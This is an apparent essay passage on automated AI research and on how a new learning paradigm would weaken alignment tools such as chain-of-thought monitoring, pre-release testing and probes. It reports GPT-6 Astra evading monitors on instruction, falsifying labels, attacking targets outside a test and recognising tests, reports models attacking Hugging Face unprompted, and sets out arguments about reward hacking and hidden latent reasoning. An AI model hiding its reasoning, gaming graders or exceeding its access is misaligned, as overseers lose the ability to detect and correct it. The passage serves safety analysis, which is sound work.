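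In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems of this type on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels matched a human reviewer's exactly about three-quarters of the time. The most common edit by far was a change to numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were less common, but each was more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

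Some of the gains were also illusory. On the programming problems, two of the four systems overfitted at least 30 per cent of the time, so better scores on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. These systems can invent new structure, but they spend most of their effort on tuning, and you can't tell from the final score whether it came from new structure or from tuning.

### A learning rule that nobody wrote

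*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes how a computer found a new rule for reinforcement learning. This is the boldest discovery so far, and it didn't come from a language model.

A reinforcement learning agent makes predictions, such as how much reward an action will bring, and uses an update rule to change its behaviour and predictions after each experience. People normally write this rule as equations and decide what the predictions mean. Oh and colleagues replaced the equations with a second neural network, the meta-network, which starts out random. They also gave each agent extra predictions with no fixed meaning, so that the search could find a use for them.

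The search has an inner and an outer loop. In simplified form, if θ stands for an agent's weights and η for the weights of the meta-network, then

θ_new = θ − α × ∂L_η/∂θ

η_new = η + β × ∂J(θ_new)/∂η

In the first line, the agent learns by taking a step of size α to reduce L_η, a quantity that the meta-network defines. The second line improves the learning rule. J measures how well the agent performs after learning, so the meta-network shifts by a step of size β towards rules that produce better agents. Oh and colleagues ran this for hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment, all sharing one meta-network.

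They found their first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games not used in the search. They then added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. They report that the rules beat or compete with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that discovery improves with more environments and greater variety among them. The extra predictions contained information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) had reported a similar result on a smaller scale, with a rule discovered in toy environments that still worked reasonably well on Atari.

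A small later test gave mixed results. *GREMLIN* (2026), an attempt to discover learning rules in randomly generated environments, compared Disco103 with DQN, an older human-designed algorithm, on six simple tasks. Disco103 did better on the games Qbert and Seaquest but not on all six tasks, which suggests that its advantage depends on the conditions. This doesn't contradict the original claims, because the test's agents read the games' memory instead of the screen and had only four million steps to learn, whereas the published evaluation used larger networks and 200 million steps. *GREMLIN*'s own discovered rule did worse than DQN on every task. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average score of 297, and the other two scored 19 and 34.

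DiscoRL, as Oh and colleagues call their discovered update rule, is a component, though a very important one. People had already chosen neural networks, reinforcement learning and the form of the agents, and the computer supplied one part of a design that they understood. One could argue for the highest grade because the update rule is so central to learning, but that would be a stretch.

It also weakens the assumption, common on both sides of the debate, that a human or an AI has to think of the new algorithm. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be a form of reinforcement learning. Automated researchers without any deep insight into it could still build and run larger searches like this one. Such searches are expensive because every step of the outer loop requires agents to learn something first. This is practical for games, but nobody could afford to train hundreds of frontier models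 to improve one rule.

### Architectures designed by AI

ASI-Arch, a system built mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes closer to the automated researcher of the two-stage scenario. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to search for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory, which needs much less computation for long texts but loses some information.

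One language-model agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains and tests the network, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The agents can consult notes on about 100 human papers. Xu and colleagues tested cheaply first and then moved the best designs to larger models:

| Stage | Size of model | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-made baseline |
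| Verification | 340 million weights | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion weights | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average |

Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points in the same final test, so Xu and colleagues say their best design gained nearly three times as much. They first published the work as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that defeated the world's best Go players. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) lists it under that title. The results better support the current title, which is more modest.

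The figure of 105 depends heavily on how many designs the team chose to verify. They took about 150 of the 1,350 candidates to the second stage, and 70 per cent of those passed, so a larger second stage would probably have produced several hundred "state-of-the-art" architectures. The finding that discoveries grow in proportion to computing power is also less significant than it seems, because any design that meets a fixed threshold counts as a discovery, and once a search has one good design, many variations on it will meet the threshold too. About 78 per cent of the successful designs that appeared after the first 900 experiments were direct modifications of earlier ones.

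The gain in the final test is also small compared with the noise. Gated DeltaNet, which people developed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in this test, mostly because of a poor result on a single benchmark. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks the agents had used during the search and 0.29 points on six new ones. The designs are probably better than DeltaNet, but a one-point difference is too small to show by how much.

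The ideas weren't especially new either. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace the source of each part of each design. It attributed 51.7 per cent of the parts across all designs to the human papers, and 48.6 per cent of those in the 105 successful designs. The best designs share a pattern in which the network sends information along several paths and learns how much to use each one. All of this belongs in the component grade.

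*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. This matters because past paradigm shifts combined data with methods, but the paper treats the two as separate tasks. Its architecture results repeat the figures of 1,773 experiments and 105 designs, so they appear to describe the same search, not an independent replication.

A stronger test came in October 2026 with *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), which used a team of 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The researchers gave each agent a background in a different science, such as Bayesian filtering, which updates estimates from noisy measurements. In each of 80 turns, one agent proposed a change, two others reviewed it, and a fourth wrote the code and trained the network. Every network received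 the same amount of computing, so designs that needed more computing per word were trained on less text.

The team started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026 that keeps a matrix of what it has read and uses the current word to look things up in it. The agents' best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that contributes to the output regardless of the current word. It beat the original at 150 million weights. Liu and colleagues then trained it with 1.3 billion weights, and it again beat the original in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval.

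By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment. The two tests therefore used roughly

6 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (1.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations

6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × 10^11 ≈ 7.8 × 10^20 operations

The advantage held across an almost 60-fold increase in scale, which has not been shown for most AI-made designs. But training GPT-3 took nearly 400 times as much computing as the larger test.

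The way people organised the research also affected what the same model could discover. When Liu and colleagues removed the scientific backgrounds, the team stopped improving early. It also did worse when the agents lost their private notes, or when they all got equal turns regardless of their results. Better ways of organising the research might therefore get more out of today's models.

| Discovery | Grade | What people supplied |
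|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling and tiling rules | Tuning | A working program and a score |
| AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method | Invention, but not in machine learning | The problem, a score and a simple search program |
| DiscoRL | Component | The games and the rest of the learning system |
| ASI-Arch's best designs | Component | DeltaNet, about 100 papers and most of the score |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Component | Gated DeltaNet-2, the data and the limits of the search |

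### What these searches would miss

No discovery in the table is a new paradigm, but the searches all gave the AI little chance of finding one. Liu and colleagues let their agents change how the network stores and reads its memory, but kept its depth, training data and training method fixed. The agents therefore could not have tried a system that learns without a separate training phase.

The scoring works against radical ideas too. Liu and colleagues reward an agent according to

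reward = max(0, U_new − U_best)

where U combines the three measures of quality and U_best is the score of the best design so far. An idea that falls just short of the record earns nothing, exactly like one that crashes. The system does reserve some turns for agents whose ideas have had few tests, but 80 turns among 16 agents is only five each on average. A new way of learning would have to overtake the product of years of human refinement within a handful of attempts.

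Searches also drop designs for being slow. Liu and colleagues reject any design whose training steps take more than 1.2 times as long as the original's, and ASI-Arch stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. These limits are sensible ways to save money, but they could exclude a promising method, because new methods often run slowly until someone writes special code for them. Some advances, like the transformer, also show most of their value only in large models.

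For these reasons, the absence of a new paradigm is only weak evidence about whether AI systems can find one. Even if a team of agents searched more widely, spent longer on each idea and were rewarded for promising failures, they might still only rearrange ideas from human papers.

### Research without a score

Much of the work that leads to a paradigm has no score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested two such cases by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Even so, the agents failed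 at the part of research that AlphaEvolve's users do for it.

This roughly fits what Greenblatt expects. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined systems that are far better than people at anything with quick feedback, such as writing kernels, and pretty good at the rest of research. The disagreement is about whether today's systems are already pretty good at the rest, and whether that would be enough to discover a new paradigm.

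AI companies report faster progress, using measures they define and apply themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the index at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

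Neither measure distinguishes tuning existing methods from inventing new ones. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research by running experiments and fixing code without proposing a new method, and OpenAI's definition explicitly leaves the choice of problems to people. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would have to choose more of the problems itself.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think policymakers lack a reliable view of how far companies have automated AI research and rely too much on what the companies choose to disclose. The main exception is METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic says the assessment found that AI still can't make the most important contributions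 alone.

### The comparison with mathematics

AI has gone further in mathematics than in machine learning, so mathematics may show what comes next. Genewein and colleagues mention several results from 2026:

- OpenAI's proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid
- Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step
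- Candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems
- A proposed proof, also in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage in speed

Some of these results still need checking, and the third is surprising enough that it matters that it is only a candidate. But together they make it hard to argue that language models only repeat what people have written. They all solve problems that people had already stated (the equations, the hypothesis and the conjecture), and everyone knew what a solution would look like.

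Patel's objection that settling such questions is different from inventing group theory therefore still applies to the new results. He also suggested a possible reason for AI's success. Mathematics has many specialities, and no one person knows enough about all of them to see every connection. A model trained on all of them can combine them and find results that were already within reach. If so, progress may slow once the easy combinations are gone, and Patel wondered whether machine learning has a similar supply. Greenblatt thinks it has a smaller one, because it has fewer deep specialities to combine.

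The team of AI agents that Liu and colleagues built gives some reason to think the reserve is larger than that. The agents borrowed ideas from other sciences, and they found worse designs when they lacked those scientific backgrounds. Other sciences have many ideas to offer even if machine learning has few. An AI system could also borrow from the brain research that Byrnes would use as a guide.

The history of group theory gives Greenblatt some support, because it shows that work on a known problem can lead to a new theory. Group theory grew largely out of a question mathematicians had already posed, whether a formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every fifth-degree equation. The search for a new learning paradigm also starts from a question that everyone in the field is asking, how to get more ability out of the same data and computing power. Finding the answer may take a strange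 idea, but anyone can recognise the result once it works.

That argument applies only to the finished product. Before the first good result, a researcher has to keep working on something that does worse than existing methods, and judge whether it is failing for a fixable reason. Mathematicians face the same problem with unfinished proofs. The AI systems that solved the open problems must have overcome it somehow, which is the most encouraging evidence that AI can do the same in machine learning. But unlike an attempt at a proof, each attempt at a new learning method requires a training run as well as thinking.

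In Google DeepMind's post, the mathematician Terence Tao described a more limited role for AlphaEvolve. He said it lets mathematicians quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find a rigorous proof. AI could contribute in the same way to a new paradigm whose central idea came from people.

### A test that would settle it

The clearest evidence that today's AI systems can discover a new paradigm would be a learning method that came from an AI system, beat the standard method over several orders of magnitude of computing power, and worked for an independent team. No result so far meets all three conditions.

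To show that the idea came from AI, people could set the goal but could not supply the starting design or the list of parts that may change. The agents' full records would have to be open to inspection, because a model trained on nearly every machine learning paper can easily present an old idea as new. ASI-Arch's reliance on human papers shows how often this could happen.

For the comparison itself, the testers would train models with both methods at, say, five budgets, each ten times the last. At every budget *C* they would calculate

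m(C) = computing the standard recipe needs to match the new method ÷ C

If *m* is 2 at every budget, the new method halves the cost of training, a useful but ordinary gain. If *m* rises from 2 to 4 to 8 as the budget grows, the method may be the start of something like the transformer. If *m* falls towards 1, the advantage is limited to small models. Researchers should also spend as much effort tuning the standard recipe as the agents spent on their own method, because a heavily tuned design will often beat an untuned one.

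A range from 3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^23 operations would end at the scale of GPT-3. At the price that one of Byrnes's readers gave for 2025, about $200,000 for the largest run, training both methods at all five budgets would cost

2 × $200,000 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ $444,000

Adjusting the settings would add to the cost, but a well-funded university group could still afford it, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on the company that made the discovery to replicate it.

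A component could pass this test, so to count as a new paradigm, the method would also have to do something that the standard recipe fails to do at any budget. For example, it might learn a new job from a few weeks of experience and keep that skill without forgetting others.

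## What a change of paradigm does to alignment methods

Researchers developed most of today's alignment methods for large language models, and each method relies on some property of those models. A new paradigm could keep some of these properties and remove others. A successor that replaced only the transformer might still learn from human text, write out its reasoning and keep its weights fixed after release. A system that learned everything from its own experience might do none of these things.

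| Method | Property it relies on | Change that would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like dispositions learned from text | Most of the model's ability comes from imitating human writing | Reinforcement learning supplies most of the ability | A human-like starting point if the new system builds on a language model, otherwise only the reward that people design |
| Reading the chain of thought | Long reasoning has to pass through words | The model passes vectors between steps, or does more before it writes anything | Checks on actions, tools that read internal numbers, perhaps a second model that translates them |
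| Testing before release | Users get the same weights that the developer tested | The system keeps learning in use | Repeated tests, saved versions and monitoring |
| Interpretability tools, which examine a network's insides | Researchers know where to look and have examples to compare | New internal structures, or concepts that people lack | Simple tools that work on any set of internal numbers, after retraining |
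| Training on human or AI feedback | The model already behaves well some of the time, and training stays close to what it learned from text | The reward has to build all behaviour from nothing | Feedback as one part of the reward, with more risk that the system learns to fool the grader |
| Security and access limits | Few organisations can train a leading model | Training becomes cheap | Protection for one company's model, but not against similar models built elsewhere |

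Some of these changes don't need a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues classify continual learning as an evolution of current methods, and OpenAI has already released a model that does part of its reasoning without words.

The last row depends more on what a system costs to train than on how it learns. A company can guard its weights and refuse dangerous requests, but this helps only while few others can build an equally capable model. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a gaming GPU would be enough for a superintelligence, so he expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once they knew how. If the successor needed a large data centre, these measures would work about as well as they do now.

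### Why long reasoning passes through words

A transformer reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. To produce a token, it passes vectors (lists of numbers) up through a stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but no layer can use results from the layers above it. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform only about 100 steps that each depend on the last before it has to write a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model must write intermediate results in its chain of thought, which serves as its working memory, and feed them back in at the bottom layer.

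*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research showing that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a model's written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal it. Overseers can look in this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, which its final answer might not show. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from most of the major AI companies, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Overseers could lose it if companies changed how they reward models in training, or adopted latent reasoning, which uses internal numbers instead of text (the "neuralese" of *AI 2027*).

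Words are also a narrow channel. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each token it writes carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

of information to the next step. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

or almost 4,000 times as much. A model wouldn't use all of that capacity, so the ratio overstates the practical difference. But the narrow channel has a real cost, because a model that writes down one word has to leave out the alternatives it was considering. A vector can keep several of them open.

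Developers have two main ways to widen the channel. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Hao and colleagues trained language models to reason in vectors. These models feed the vector from the top layer back in at the bottom without turning it into a word.

The other way is the looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. Such a model sends tokens through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). A block of 20 layers that runs eight times does 160 layers of successive processing with the weights of only 20. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. That gives companies a reason to use them if their customers complain about the cost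 of AI.

Models become much harder to oversee when they reason in vectors instead of words. Anyone who knows the language can read a chain of thought, show it to a colleague and compare it with what the model did next. A vector has no agreed meaning, so researchers would have to train another program to interpret it, and they would have no written record to check the interpretation against. Such a record matters most after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

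Lermen cites evidence that even current models don't always reason in the text they write, and that the text becomes a less faithful account of their reasoning as models get larger. Transformers can also use meaningless filler tokens to carry out hidden computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore proposes separate measures of legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needed. Latent reasoning would mainly reduce coverage, because a model could write clear English while leaving out the important part of its reasoning.

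*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what a developer would need before relying on chain-of-thought monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Models would have to keep producing reasoning that a monitor can read, or the developer would have to train another model to translate unreadable reasoning. The developer would also have to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe using only the thinking it does before writing anything.

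### Astra's monitorability

Both requirements became harder to meet in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn reports that part of Astra's network is a looped transformer, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

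OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measurements. OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks another model, called the monitor, a question about Astra's behaviour. For example, testers may put a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. They may also ask whether Astra tried to cheat on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything together. Its score is

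share of real cases it detects × share of innocent cases it clears

so a monitor that detects 90 per cent of the real cases and clears 80 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, with some exceptions. On one set of health questions, the testers' intervention changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the intervention. When the monitor was given only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint.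 It generally did worse on Astra than on the predecessor when it was given everything.

Astra can also do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a mode with the reasoning switched off, but the ability still matters because it shows how much the model can work out before it writes anything a monitor can read.

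OpenAI also found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at following instructions about the form of its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. OpenAI considers this undesirable because the more control a model has over how its reasoning looks, the less reason overseers have to trust what they read. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

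It isn't clear how much the looping contributed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. But OpenAI's statement covers only control, and looping could be expected to affect how much a model can do before it writes. Separating this effect from the effects of better training would require comparing looped and ordinary models that had the same training.

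Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Automated researchers could have the same incentive as human ones. Lermen suggests that an automated researcher trying to make models cheaper and more capable may adopt latent reasoning because it works. In the two-stage scenario, people could lose the ability to read a model's chain of thought as a side effect of an improvement that an AI system proposed to cut costs.

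OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity and methods that get models to confess what they have done. It also warns that similar losses in future generations of models would probably soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

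### What a test before release can show

A safety test is useful because it supports a prediction. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it had to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when

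p ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015 per cent

The clean result is therefore good evidence that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.015 per cent.

The calculation assumes that every run uses the same model that users will get, which is true if the weights are frozen. If the system keeps learning after release, *p* changes over time, and the test measures only its starting value, which isn't enough to calculate later ones.

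In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that the change would be hard to see because it comes from inside the system. Engineers already know that a model may behave badly in situations unlike its training. A continual learner can create such a situation for itself by thinking of a new plan or understanding its surroundings differently. He writes that even if it has good intentions at one moment, it becomes a different AGI as it runs.

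Suppose a company tests an AI accountant and finds that it never approves a false invoice. After six months of work, the system has learned which invoices nobody checks. The company can't tell from the test whether the system will exploit this knowledge, because the system didn't have it then.

Small changes in what a system knows can have large effects on its behaviour. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). The weights were identical in both cases, and a system that learns on the job takes in far more new information every day than that change to the instructions contained.

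Developers could collect what a system has learned, test the updated version and only then release it. Continual learning would become a series of frequent releases, each with frozen weights. This would preserve much of the value of testing, but it would delay the benefit customers want, a system that learns their work while doing it. If a thousand customers each had a copy that learned separately, the developer would have a thousand different systems to test. Occasional checks on individual decisions wouldn't solve the problem either. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a new company. A reviewer would lack the knowledge the AI had built up in that time, and might have to repeat much of the project to judge a single decision.

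Byrnes also sees an advantage in continual learning. Researchers worry that a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. If the system never stops learning, its reward can correct such an error soon after it appears. But the correction comes too late for irreversible actions, such as building another AI or permanently altering the reward. A system may also avoid experiences that would change it, just as a person may refuse an addictive drug to avoid addiction.

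Tests of frozen models are already harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise them. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples mentioned the possibility of a test. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. A new paradigm that allowed continual learning would further weaken these tests.

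### Why Byrnes expects the next systems to be ruthless

Byrnes agrees with most alignment researchers that today's language models aren't plotting against their users. He thinks this is because of how the models learn, and that it wouldn't be true of the kind of system he expects to replace them.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that competent behaviour needs an explanation, since an AI that founds a successful company can't be choosing its actions at random. It claims that only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have learned to imitate people, and so does what a skilled human would do in the same situation. Or it may want some future outcome and search for actions that bring it about, which the paper calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms produce consequentialism because they are designed to find the actions that maximise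 an objective.

For language models, Byrnes puts the share of imitation at 99 per cent. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10^−50 |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1 per cent |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1 per cent |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30 per cent |

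The total improvement is about 49.5 factors of ten, and predicting text accounts for 47 of them, or 95 per cent. Kindness in human writing is usually sincere and seldom part of a plot, so a model that imitates it will usually stay kind when circumstances change.

A reinforcement learner can observe people without becoming like them. Byrnes imagines seeing a man in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that people who stand there get ice cream, and may use that knowledge to get some. Seeing the queue doesn't make the observer want to fit in or treat the others fairly. Most people do want these things, and Byrnes thinks this leads them to assume that any intelligent being would. In his view, evolution had to build social instincts into the human brain's reward system, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for an AI.

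The usual remedy, training on feedback, depends on a restriction that a new paradigm might not allow. Developers typically train a language model to maximise something like

score from the grader − β × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how far the model's outputs have shifted from those it learned from text, and β sets the penalty for shifting. With a small penalty, the model finds odd outputs that the grader overrates. These are usually harmless, such as the same word repeated over and over, because the model becomes less capable as it moves away from human text. A system that gets all its ability from reward has no original model to stay close to. If it learns powerfully enough to be useful, Byrnes expects it to exploit the grader's mistakes intelligently. A reward for not lying, for example, also rewards lying without getting caught.

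He applies this to language models too. Either they keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or developers change them until their ability comes from pursuing outcomes, and lose the benefit of imitation. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a first step toward that change, and he mentions reports that the reasoning models of 2025 lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

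The evidence since then is mixed. Fine-tuning now uses so much of the computing that a figure of 99 per cent for imitation may be out of date. On Byrnes's account, this should have made the models behave worse. Yet OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was slightly larger when it excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of text to the grading in reinforcement learning. Developers can evidently improve behaviour while increasing ability, at least for one generation and on tasks that a monitor can judge. But Astra still starts from human text, so the result doesn't show how a model trained without it would behave.

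### If the successor starts from a language model

A new method may not replace imitation, because developers may combine it with language models, as Greenblatt expects. One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that such a system might pursue outcomes and still have goals it first learned from people. Human scientists and entrepreneurs pursue outcomes very effectively, and most of them aren't ruthless.

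Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He asks whether they would invent new sciences, as people have done since the Stone Age, and thinks present models couldn't. If an improved version could, it would have to keep changing its weights, and it would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection has to depend on what works, or errors would build up. Over the centuries, what the models first learned from people would make up less and less of their knowledge.

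Suppose that each month a system learns from new experience equal in amount to a tenth of its original training data. After *n* months, the original data make up

1 ÷ (1 + n/10)

of everything it has learned from. The share falls to a half after 10 months and to a tenth after seven and a half years. If nothing else in the new experience teaches the system to be decent, Byrnes has reason to worry.

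Another reader, moderately optimistic about alignment, replied that developers can control what goes into the new experience. They already give models character training, which teaches a consistent and decent personality, and they could continue it while the system keeps learning. If character training always made up a tenth of the new material, its share of all the material would approach a tenth. The system could also check each lesson against its existing values before accepting it, much as people interpret new experiences using what they already believe. This reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that these measures would keep an AGI's character intact, but was more nervous about superintelligence.

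The reader also questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. People learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. When people pursue a goal, they often notice if achieving it would conflict with their deeper values, and change course.

These replies show that Byrnes's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but they leave open how much character training is enough. If character training made up a tenth of the data, it could influence the system strongly, or the system could learn to treat it as a formality and learn what gets results from the other nine-tenths. Developers could study this now by letting a language model keep learning from a task with a tempting shortcut and measuring how its behaviour changes with different amounts of character training.

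The replies also help only if the successor includes a language model. *How hard a problem is alignment?* says its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. Much of that reassurance would no longer apply to a new system that learned entirely from its own experience.

Byrnes sees some hope for such a system. Programmers would write its reward directly, whereas evolution could shape human desires only indirectly. He estimates that the brain's rules for compassion and following social norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. If researchers worked out those rules, they might be able to give a new kind of AI something similar.

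### Which methods have already transferred

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo et al., 2024) applied interpretability methods developed for transformers to recurrent neural networks, including Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text.

They tried three kinds of tool. The tuned lens shows which word a network would predict partway through its computation. Steering adds a vector to the network's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Probes are used to find what a network internally represents as true, even when it has been trained to give false answers in certain circumstances. Most of the tools worked, and the compressed summary made it possible to improve some of them.

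A probe shows why this is possible. In its simplest form, it calculates

score = w · h + b

where *h* is a vector from inside the network, and *w* and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples, such as true and false statements. A high score means that the vector resembles those from true statements. The formula works for any network that has vectors to read. It would fail if the network stored the information in a more complicated form, or if people couldn't supply the examples. More detailed tools, which trace how particular parts of a transformer work together, depend much more on the design.

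Probes can also recover some of what a chain of thought leaves out. According to Lermen, Anthropic's probes found signs in 29 per cent of transcripts that Claude Mythos Preview recognised it was being tested, but the model mentioned this in only about 1 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour increased modestly, which suggests that the signal influences what the model does. Developers of latent-reasoning models could use similar tools on the vectors that replace the text. They would still need to know in advance what to look for, while a person reading a chain of thought can notice something unexpected.

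Astra provides a more recent test of other methods, since part of its network is looped. OpenAI's training against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, worked better than before, with the share of failed attacks rising from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Monitoring based only on actions also improved. But the looping is limited, and OpenAI changed much else at the same time, so these results show only that the methods can still work after a modest change of architecture.

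Mamba, RWKV and Astra all learned mainly by predicting human text. Results from these models support Christiano's 2016 view that work on familiar systems would carry over to related ones, but they are weak evidence about a successor that learns from its own experience, which may not organise its knowledge around human concepts. Researchers could now try the same tools on agents trained with DiscoRL's machine-made learning rule, or on Dreamer 4, which practised in its own simulation of Minecraft. If probes could predict such an agent's next actions, and kept working as it learned, researchers would have more reason to expect them to work on a new paradigm.

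## Can AI researchers align their successors?

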